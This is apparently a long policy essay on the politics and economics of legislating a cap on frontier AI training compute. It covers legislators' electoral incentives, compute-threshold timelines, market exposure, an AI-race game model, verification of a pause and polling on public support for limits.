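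The comparison with AI is loose. Few voters hear about flood-control grants, whereas a ban on superintelligence would make national news. The main results also concern presidents rather than legislators. Healy and Malhotra's estimates for Senate elections were too imprecise for firm conclusions, though the estimated effect of preparedness was again close to zero. They acknowledge that governments sometimes spend heavily on prevention, as the United States did on airport security after the September 11 attacks. Hardly anyone would see an inspector checking a data center's computing records, though, whereas every passenger sees airport security.

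A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. Experts were warning about California's levees in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In New Orleans, the effect faded. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of voters called flood protection their top rebuilding concern. The second question was narrower, but that can hardly explain the whole drop.

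Governments sometimes accept losses now for benefits much later. Jacobs's *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) studied how this happened with pensions, where a government can collect more today to pay for retirements decades away. According to the policy scholar Jonathan Boston, the study covers Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States and sets out three conditions for such policies. Leaders need to feel electorally safe and to expect a good long-term return for society. They also need institutions strong enough to carry the policy through, because interest groups would rather take something from each other than give something up now for a later gain.

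The second condition is the hardest for a development limit to meet. Actuaries can project a pension deficit from wages, births and deaths, but legislators have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a future model will escape human control. The third condition is easier to meet in Britain than in the United States, where most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate.

### A member in a marginal seat

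The numbers in this example are invented. A first-term member of the US House expects to win by 4,000 votes, 144,000 to 140,000, and has to decide whether to vote for a development limit. Of her opponent's voters, 60 percent, or 84,000 people, favor the limit. If she votes for it, 1 percent of them would switch to her, a gain of 840 voters.

A campaign group that opposes the limit would then spend $2 million on advertisements against her, which need not mention AI. If moving one of her voters to her opponent costs $1,000, she would lose 2,000 voters. Each voter who switches changes the lead by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Her net loss of 1,160 voters would therefore reduce her lead by 2,320 votes, from 4,000 to 1,680.

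Voting for the limit improves her position only if

*V* × *p* × *k* > *S* / *c*

*V* is the number of people voting for her opponent, *p* is the share of them who favor the limit, and *k* is the share of that group who would switch to her because of it. *S* is the hostile spending, and *c* is the cost of moving one voter. The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented case | Voters gained | Voters lost | Final lead |
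|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% favor the limit, 1% of them switch, $2 million spent | 840 | 2,000 | 1,680 |
| 100% favor the limit | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 3% of supporters switch | 2,520 | 2,000 | 5,040 |
| $4 million spent | 840 | 4,000 | −2,320 |

Even if all her opponent's voters favored the limit, she would lose more voters than she gained. The result depends on the share of supporters who would switch their vote. To break even against $2 million of spending, she needs 2,000 of the 84,000 supporters to switch, or about 2.4 percent. A poll that asks only whether people favor a limit measures the 60 percent who do, but not the 1 percent of them who would switch.

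The break-even share depends on how well the advertising works. If it cost $5,000 to move a voter, the group's $2 million would move only 400, and she would gain more voters than she lost if 0.5 percent of supporters switched. The attack also might not come. If she put the chance of a $2 million campaign at three in ten, her expected loss would be 600 voters, fewer than the 840 she expects to gain.

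A legislator who is already winning might stay silent even if backing a limit would gain her votes. A bigger lead is worth little to her, while a $4 million campaign against her would unseat her. A group that opposes limits can therefore deter other legislators by defeating one or two.

The example leaves out her own voters who dislike the limit and any friendly group that spends money to defend her. It also assumes that staying silent does her no political harm, which would no longer hold if her opponent endorsed the limit first.

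### Backbenchers, leaders, ministers and peers

A backbencher (a member of parliament with no post in the government or the opposition leadership) can get credit for calling for a ban without having to implement it. The main risk may be losing favor with party leaders, who decide promotions.

Party leaders have to think about all their candidates at once. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), summarizes a theory by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins in which a party's reputation affects each member's chances of re-election. The majority party therefore gives its leaders control of the agenda, and they schedule bills that unite the party and keep divisive ones off the floor. Democrats disagree about AI. Casar has proposed a ban, while Khanna has proposed an agreement with China. A Democratic leader could have good reason to avoid a vote on a limit even if most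 of the party supported it, because the members whose re-election it would endanger might hold the marginal seats that give the party its majority.

Ministers gain little from just stating a position, because people expect them to act on it. A minister who backed a limit would have to fund inspectors and answer for any investment that left the country. British ministers must also defend the government's policy in public or resign, so one who privately favored a ban would usually keep quiet. But the public would also blame ministers for failing to act in a crisis. Emergency powers therefore appeal to them, since these have few drawbacks until a minister uses them.

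Hostile advertising can't unseat members of an unelected chamber such as Britain's House of Lords, because they don't face elections. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) describes the Lords as free of the short-term electoral motives of other chambers and as a traditional defender of long-term interests. But the Lords can usually only delay a bill that the Commons is determined to pass, and they can't make the Commons pass one of theirs. Peers who back a limit are less likely than elected legislators to be seeking votes, but their support also does less to bring the limit about.

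### Acting from conviction

Politicians also act on what they believe, and all of these theories are compatible with that. Mayhew assumed that members single-mindedly seek re-election in order to work out what would follow, not to describe real people. Arnold thought that members consider re-election first and use other criteria when the options look electorally equal. Cox and McCubbins include good public policy among members' goals. DeLong finds a similar emphasis on ideas in Wilson's book, which traces some of regulators' choices to what they learned in college.

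Conviction should therefore matter most where the electoral stakes are small. If the member in the example led by 40,000 votes instead of 4,000, she could lose 2,320 of them with little risk to her seat. A member who planned to retire would be even freer to vote on conviction. That doesn't necessarily help a limit, because some legislators sincerely believe a limit would delay medical advances or let China take the lead.

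A signature on a statement is weak evidence of conviction, since a member who wanted only the credit would sign too. It is also weak evidence for Mayhew's theory that members take public stands to win votes, because if every stand counts as a bid for votes, no behavior could prove the theory wrong. A stand that risks the member's seat is more informative. Conviction would be a more plausible explanation if a member in a marginal seat voted for a limit after a wealthy group had threatened to spend against the limit's supporters.

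### Before and after a visible accident

The theories predict that legislators will often speak about the danger but rarely vote on a limit until an accident makes the danger visible. The security breaches of July 2026 only partly fit that description. They helped prompt both superintelligence bills, but the known victims were organizations, and most people would not have noticed any effect on their own lives.

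*Assessing the Lay of the Land* discusses a similar problem with asteroid defense, which few people oppose but no strong group promotes. An impact on a city would immediately change the politics, and the text advises advocates to have a complete plan ready. ControlAI has prepared such a plan for superintelligence, with draft provisions on offenses, inspections and emergency powers.

Even after a serious accident, legislators might choose something other than a limit. If an AI system shut down a group of hospitals, they could compensate the patients and tighten the rules on hospital computer security. Supporters of a limit would have to persuade them that the accident was also a warning about more capable models. Corporate misconduct often turns the public against the companies involved, but its record of leading to policy change is mixed, especially in the United States, according to the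 Niskanen Center's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy*.

Supporters would also have limited time to act after an accident. In New Orleans, concern about flood protection was still high more than a year after Katrina but had almost disappeared within three years. If a legislature passed a development limit without such an accident, and with the votes of members in marginal seats, that would be strong evidence against these predictions.

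## Whether a limit on future models costs anything today

A legislator would have less to fear from attack ads if the limit she supported hurt none of her constituents. Supporters of a cap on future models can argue that it wouldn't, because a cap set above every existing model would leave those models legal, and the jobs and services that use AI today run on them. Voters would therefore have no losses to notice, in Arnold's terms, and a legislator could back the cap at little political risk.

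*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a limit of roughly this kind. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development. Under the plan, states would forbid training above a compute threshold but let people keep using existing models, partly to make the plan more politically acceptable. It would still affect some people immediately. Owners of large clusters of AI chips would have to consolidate them in monitored data centers, and governments would restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would require some such restrictions. Researchers working on training efficiency would have to stop work they are doing now, though there are too few of them to matter much in an election.

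### Models already above the threshold

The argument fails if the cap is low enough to cover existing models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing used in AI, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the American bill's threshold of 10^25 operations, and it could not rule out another 22. The list includes GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and three video generators. Seven of the models came from French, Chinese and Saudi companies. The count is more than a year old, so the number is higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

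Companies could keep selling the models they had already released. But the pause would also forbid fine-tuning, which would affect more than the developers. Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. On a literal reading of the bill, a bank that fine-tunes this model to handle its own paperwork would have to stop.

A threshold of 10^26 operations, as in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would still cover existing models. The first model above that level in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A cap would have to be higher than that to exempt every known model.

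A limit is much less likely to affect narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Epoch AI also searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations in biology, audio generation and game playing, and found none. In mid-2025, even the low American threshold would not have affected any known model for predicting the shapes of proteins.

### How long a cap stays painless

A cap that affects no model today will eventually affect one, because developers keep increasing their training runs. Let *L* be the cap, *C* the largest training run so far, and *g* the factor by which the largest run grows each year. After *t* years the largest run is *C* × *g*^*t*. Setting this equal to *L* and solving for *t* gives

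*t* = ln(*L*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

If the cap is 20 times the largest run and runs grow fourfold each year, *t* is 3.00 / 1.39, or about 2.2 years.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. The table uses those rates and starts from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

| Cap (operations) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Years at 4× growth | Years at 5× | Years at 6× | Date reached at 5× |
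|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10^27 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | December 2025 |
| 10^28 | 20 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | May 2027 |
| 10^29 | 200 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 | Autumn 2028 |

For a cap of 10^25, which has already been crossed, the formula gives −2.4 years, which puts the crossing in early 2023, about when OpenAI released GPT-4.

These periods start at the release of Grok 4, not when a law passes. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 operations by December 2026. A legislature that then set the limit at 10^28, expecting nearly two years before any run reached it, would have about five months. Developers also seldom publish their training compute, so the largest actual run may be much larger than the largest known one.

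Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if that trend ends. Without further increases in training time, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about threefold, and developers would reach a cap set at 20 times the largest run in 2.8 years instead of 1.9. They could make up the difference by using more chips.

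Better training methods create a different problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. To hold capability steady, officials would have to lower the cap by the same factor, *a*, and the formula becomes

*t* = ln(*L*/*C*) / (ln(*g*) + ln(*a*))

If the cap starts at 20 times the largest run and runs grow fivefold a year, *t* falls to 1.1 years when *a* is 3 and to about six months when *a* is 60. A legislature can delay the point at which a cap constrains developers by not updating it, but the cap then prevents less.

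Developers would lose the ability to build the next model once *t* had passed. Their customers would keep every existing service and miss out only on improvements.

### Work that depends on future models

Even if future models were capped, much of the value of AI could still come from models already on sale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity so far appeared small. A law firm that has yet to try a 2026 model could benefit from it for years without needing a 2028 one.

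Data center construction depends more on expected demand. Carollo and colleagues attribute the boom to both current and expected demand for AI services. According to Jason Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), companies spend about $840 billion a year on American data centers and the equipment in them, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom.

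The effect was surprisingly small. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumed that three-quarters of the extra went to imports, which don't add to American GDP. So data center construction alone had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Together with the stock market boom that came with it, it had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and reduced unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. In the model, if both booms ended, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, well short of a recession. That result assumes that a bust would simply reverse the effects of a boom, which Furman doesn't take for granted.

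A development limit probably wouldn't end the data center boom. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute doesn't go to frontier AI, and the chips that run existing models would still be needed. The limit might only stop investment from growing. Furman estimates that if investment levels off at its expected rate for the end of 2026, GDP in late 2028 will be about 0.45 percent higher than without the boom. If investment instead keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, GDP will be about 0.7 percent higher. By these estimates, a limit that stopped the growth would lower GDP in late 2028 by about a quarter of a percent.

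Legislators have heard that AI spending produced half or more of American growth in 2025. *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, in The Spokesman-Review, traces how such estimates became conventional wisdom. President Trump and his advisers took them as proof that regulation must not get in the way, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez saw an economy dangerously addicted to AI. Economists at Goldman Sachs later put the contribution of AI investment at "basically zero", mainly because of imports. *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*, in Hindustan Times, describes a similar correction for early 2026. Computer spending seemed to supply 1.7 points of the 2 percent annualized growth, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports. A legislator who still believes the uncorrected figures will greatly overestimate the economic danger of a limit.

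### Share prices and borrowing

A limit on future models can lose investors money today because share prices include the profits they expect from those models. Imagine a company whose shares trade at $100, of which $60 reflects products built on existing models and $40 reflects models that a cap would forbid. If the cap became certain, the price should fall to $60 at once, even if the cap would not affect any training run for two years. If investors gave the bill a one-in-20 chance of passing, the price would fall by only $2. A legislator can therefore sponsor a ban with little effect on shareholders while nobody expects it to pass, but their losses grow once it has enough votes to become a real possibility.

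Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that share prices still looked "stretched" and depended heavily on AI companies delivering the expected profits (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The European Central Bank also judged, in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), that valuations relied on very ambitious earnings expectations.

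Some of those expectations clearly concern future models. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that AI shares swung wildly over the summer because of fears that development might slow, as it would under a legal limit.

Debt spreads the risk beyond shareholders. The biggest operators of AI data centers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England estimated their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if expectations of future AI revenue fell. In July it had calculated that a sharp fall in AI shares could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial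 stability risks, Bank of England warns*. That figure is for a hypothetical crash, and the Bank was not discussing a limit on AI.

Markets have also absorbed large losses without a wider crisis. Companies on the Nasdaq composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, then recovered part of it. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the effects on other markets had so far been limited.

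How much a limit would reduce expected revenue depends on where investors expect the profits to come from. The Bank of England said in July that for investors' bets to pay off, AI would need widespread profitable adoption, new infrastructure and easy access to finance (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets*, 2026). A limit would allow all three. But if customers are holding back because current models make too many mistakes, adoption may depend on better models.

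If AI shares are overpriced, they may fall whether or not anyone limits development. But if they fell just after a legislator voted for a limit, voters whose retirement savings shrank could blame that vote. The argument that a limit would be painless is therefore much stronger for people who use AI than for people who have invested in it, and many voters do both.

### Why waiting may raise the cost

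Legislators who find these drawbacks too great might prefer to wait for clearer evidence of danger. Barnett argues that the longer they wait, the harder a limit will be to adopt, because the immediate drawbacks of restraint will become more visible as companies, armies and ordinary people come to rely on AI. Investors will also have committed more money on the assumption of continued progress, and AI companies will have more political influence.

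The borrowing figures support the point about investment. Until recently, the major AI companies paid for their data centers almost entirely out of earnings, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog. In late 2025 their capital spending began to exceed their operating cash flow, and they raised over $100 billion in new debt. Creditors have a stake in future AI revenue that they didn't have two years ago.

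Waiting also makes a limit harder to enforce. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and anyone can copy the finished file. If a developer trained a catastrophically dangerous model, other governments could not verify that it had deleted every copy, so they would have to monitor how people used AI, including on small clusters of chips. That would make it very difficult to keep the promise to leave current uses alone. Barnett warns that if governments didn't trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, which would also shut down existing services.

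Among these changes, Barnett classes the influence of AI companies as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Advances in training methods are almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget them. There is no reliable way to tell when a point of no return is near, so Barnett advises governments to act early. Barnett recommends that they first track AI chips, keep their production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor them, and require companies to report what their models can do. None of these steps limits AI development, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little.

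The political case for acting soon is less certain. Job losses or misuse might turn the public against AI, as Barnett acknowledges, which would make a limit easier to pass. If AI shares fell for other reasons, a limit would also destroy less market value. Legislators who wait may also learn more about the danger. But even if the politics improved in these ways, that would not stop chips from spreading or training methods from improving.

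### If a rival does not stop

A country that stopped developing frontier AI might fall behind one that continued. The usual example is the United States stopping while China continues. This harm would begin only when the cap started to block new models, but it could be far greater than a fall in share prices if AI determines which country has the stronger military. Many critics conclude that each country does best by racing, whatever the other does.

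Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to test that conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published both the 2023 letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition. In their model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A state that builds it first and keeps control receives a payoff of 1. The other receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the state that builds it first loses control, both states lose *D*.

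Racing speeds up a state's AI development but makes it riskier. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure the researchers based on surveys of AI experts, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Between equally capable states, racing against a rival that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent, assuming the states are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires.

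The table applies the formulas of Roussel and colleagues to two equal states when the winner takes everything.

| Loss from catastrophe (*D*) | Rival pauses: pause | Rival pauses: race | Rival races: pause | Rival races: race | Stable outcome |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

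For example, when *D* is 1 and the rival pauses, racing yields 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, compared with 0.50 for pausing. When *D* is below 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to match the other's choice, so a joint pause can last if each trusts the other to keep it. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races.

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If *W* is 0.7, the switching points fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state has a large lead, the two may do best to make different choices. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice. When *D* is 2, the leader does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway, but the state behind does best to race in the hope of overtaking it. Both pause only once *D* reaches about 3.7.

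Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would presumably put *D* far above 9, which would make racing irrational. In practice, though, the decision to race depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are coming to see the danger as greater, and cite expert statements, polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the government institutes that followed. But no government in their list gave up any capability, and the United States withdrew its 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025. The evidence that governments' fears are growing steadily is therefore weak.

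The model's "pause" is also milder than a ban. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first and receive the full payoff, more slowly but without risk. Under the proposed prohibitions, neither state would receive it while the ban lasted. Although the model treats a country as a single player, Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing an election every four years may choose differently from a country acting for its long-term survival.

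### Whether anyone could check

A joint pause requires each side to know that the other has stopped. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that there is no way to know this. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, for which inspectors can look for enrichment plants and measure uranium. A data center that trains AI, he writes, resembles one that forecasts the weather, and a finished model can be sent across a border in seconds.

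In Koonin's view, even a signed treaty would not last, because states keep agreements only until compliance becomes burdensome. Koonin thinks this has happened with greenhouse gases. Authoritarian societies could also cheat in secret, while open ones would comply visibly. Koonin also expects doctors, farmers and software developers to demand the benefits of better AI until no government could refuse. Koonin instead recommends that the United States stay in the lead, require its developers to keep records for the government, and seek narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons.

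The argument that limits are hard to verify is weaker for frontier models than for small ones. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers. Training one on 15 trillion word-pieces takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the American bill's low threshold. The largest known AI data center has computing power equal to about 700,000 high-end chips and draws about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI, which tracks such sites with satellite images and building permits. Inspectors could find a building that size, but proving what its chips were doing would be much harder. Barnett concedes that the monitoring technology has to advance beyond prototypes.

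Koonin's case gets stronger with time, though. If training methods improve until a dangerous model needs only a small cluster, there will be no large building to inspect. Barnett accepts this but concludes that governments should start tracking chips while most are still in a few large data centers. As a precedent for inspections between rivals, Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

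Koonin's point about benefits applies fully to a halt on all AI progress. A cap that allowed narrow AI and existing models would take less away from doctors and farmers, but they would still miss whatever a more capable general model could have done for them. They might also hear about those benefits from countries that had no cap.

### Two replies to the race argument

One reply is that there is no prize, because superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument and says that leaders who understood the danger would want a treaty for their own safety and would help enforce it, by military force if necessary. The supplement accepts that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95 percent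 chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of extinction. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, even those odds would not make it worthwhile to race against an equally matched rival that had paused, provided the state thought extinction at least three times as bad as winning was good. But the reply depends on persuading the leaders of every major power, and many experts put the risk far below certainty.

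*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI's reply by Leahy and Alfour, accepts that a country can put itself at a disadvantage by stopping alone. It says a country should still ban superintelligence without waiting for others, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it. But it opposes unilateral bans on the chips and current AI systems that lead up to superintelligence, since these have economic and military value. For those it proposes international agreements with monitoring and penalties that take effect only once enough countries have joined. By that standard, the American bill's pause at 10^25 operations goes too far, because it would stop much ordinary development in the United States whether or not China did the same.

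A legislature could write a similar condition into its own law, so that the cap applied only after named countries had adopted caps too. Its members could then tell voters that they had not given a rival country the lead. Investors would have less reason to sell, at least until the other countries looked likely to agree. But developers could still train larger models in the meantime, and a government that expected the cap to take effect might stockpile chips before it did.

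## How much the public supports limits, and how high it ranks them

American polls regularly show large majorities in favor of slower AI development or stricter rules. They show which side most voters would take if AI were the only question on the ballot, but not how many would choose a candidate because of it. In the hypothetical race described earlier, that number determined whether backing a limit gained or lost votes.

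Pollsters measure opinion by asking people whether they support a policy, or which of two statements is closer to their view. To measure issue priority, the weight people give an issue relative to others, they mainly ask people to rate each issue separately, pick the most important one from a list, or name a problem in their own words. Gallup (2026) uses the last method when it asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Ratings produce high figures even for minor issues, because respondents can call every issue important. An open question is the strictest test, since respondents have to think of AI without a prompt.

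### Opinion on slowing down

In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 71 percent of Americans said AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Earlier in the year, Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI rather than its development. Six in 10 thought it was moving too quickly, 3 in 10 said the pace was right, and 6 percent said it was too slow.

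Support for slowing AI development was already high in 2023, when AI hardly figured in elections. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest from an advocacy group that favors regulation, includes a YouGov poll from August 2023 in which 72 percent of voters preferred slowing down AI development. It also includes an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66 percent agreed that development needed to slow down. The wordings differ too much to show a trend.

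Americans' general attitudes to AI have worsened recently, after improving in the two previous years (Gallup, 2026). In an annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in 10 adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Among those aged 18 to 29, nearly half said so.

Support for rules is even broader than support for slowing down. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 97 percent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. The survey also asked people to choose between two priorities for the government. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 percent wanted to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules,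 and 11 percent were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was almost as high among Republicans (79 percent) as among Democrats (88 percent).

But respondents weren't asked which rules they had in mind. Someone who wanted companies to publish safety plans, as California already requires, would have given the same answer as someone who wanted to stop frontier development. The same problem affects the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, in which 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That majority could include supporters of anything from transparency rules to a ban.

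Few pollsters have asked about a ban itself. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. In a British poll that YouGov ran for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 percent favored outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Both sponsors campaign for a prohibition.

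These results come closest to measuring support for a development limit, but the American figure combines two groups. Some respondents would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe, and a licensing system might satisfy them. Others would never allow it and want a permanent ban. Neither question mentioned prison terms, a compute threshold or a halt to fine-tuning, all of which a member of Congress who voted for the Sanders–Casar bill would have to defend.

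### China, jobs and lost benefits

Some polls mention China, as opponents of a limit would. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development, to manage risks to the United States, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose careful development and 2 in 10 chose rapid development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

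The share in favor of speed in the Fox survey was about twice that in the Gallup survey, whose question didn't mention other countries. Mentioning China may explain some of the difference. But Gallup also had an "unsure" group, which the Fox results appear to lack, and asked about keeping rules where Fox asked about taking care. Measuring the effect properly would require an experiment that mentioned China to a random half of respondents.

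Most Americans want AI safety rules but also think it is important to stay ahead of other countries. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if that slowed development, and 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent must therefore have held both views (80 + 79 − 100). Gallup did not ask them to choose between the two. Advertising against a development limit would tell them they had to, and the polls give little idea of which they would choose.

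Concern about jobs probably increases support for government action. In the Bentley–Gallup survey, nearly eight in 10 people expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and 6 percent expected it to increase them. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, majorities of both younger and older people expected fewer jobs. In the Ipsos poll, almost 75 percent wanted the government to act to prevent job losses from AI, somewhat more than wanted development to slow down. Some respondents may therefore want the government to protect jobs without slowing AI development. Opponents of a limit could also point to the jobs of people who build data centers.

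Most of these polls hardly mention what people would lose from a limit. A respondent who agrees to "slower" development has no reason to think about a medical treatment that the slowdown might delay by five years. One large experiment addressed this by describing the benefits of AI before asking people to choose.

### A seven-country experiment

The experiment asked people to compare whole proposals instead of single policies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on work, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. Before each set of three, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in that field, at similar length.

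The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms set the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally. A computer combined these features at random so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a proposal's chance of being chosen, a method called a conjoint experiment.

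Respondents' strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for proposals aimed at innovation. This 12-percentage-point gap was roughly four times as large as their preference for government over firms or for international over national rules.

The 12-point figure understates how often safety won when it competed directly with innovation. In about 43 percent of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice and each type won half the time on average. If *p* is the share of the remaining pairs in which people chose safety, then

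0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p* = 0.56

This gives a *p* of about 0.6, meaning that people preferred safety in roughly three of every five direct contests. That is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 80 to 9 in the Gallup survey. Some of the difference comes from the proposals' other features, which respondents also had to weigh, and some from careless answers. Only 61 percent of respondents passed a check that they had read the instructions, though excluding the rest hardly changed the results. The wording probably also matters, because innovation sounds better as a goal than "reducing rules" does.

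The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to distinguish reliably from chance. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable favored safety more strongly, but left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences.

Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A worldwide ban would need China and the United States most, so this could matter for both superintelligence bills, which call for international agreements.

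Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite and non-elite respondents. They counted 1,632 people as elite because they had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, and 6,446 as non-elite because they had none of these. The preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among elites, but their preference for government rules over rules written by companies was 8.6 points larger.

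If legislators and their advisers think like other well-paid professionals, they may underestimate how much voters care about safety. But the gap between high-income respondents and others may partly reflect where they lived. About 48 percent of the Indian sample and 35 percent of the Chinese sample had high incomes, compared with about 13 percent in Britain, Germany and the United States. India and China also had the weakest preference for safety overall. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison by income and describe it as exploratory.

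The experiment is good evidence that people in several democracies put safety ahead of innovation when they choose between kinds of regulation. But none of the proposals involved a pause or a ban, so it is much weaker evidence that people would accept a law that prohibited building some AI models.

### How voters rank AI

AI fares worse when voters consider it alongside other issues. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026) before the midterm elections, 44 percent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The economy came first, at 84 percent. AI was just behind gun policy (45 percent) and just ahead of the size and scope of the federal government (43 percent).

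Even this modest figure overstates how high voters rank AI. The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. That voter would weigh a candidate's popular position on AI against about seven other issues.

The survey also shows a much wider party gap than opinion polls do. AI was very important to 54 percent of voters who supported Democratic candidates but only 34 percent of those who supported Republicans. In the Gallup survey on safety rules, the two parties were only nine points apart. Many Republicans agree with Democrats about the rules but are less likely to let the issue decide their vote. If a Democratic legislator backs a limit, the voters who care most about it may therefore already support her. They could still help her in a primary against other Democrats.

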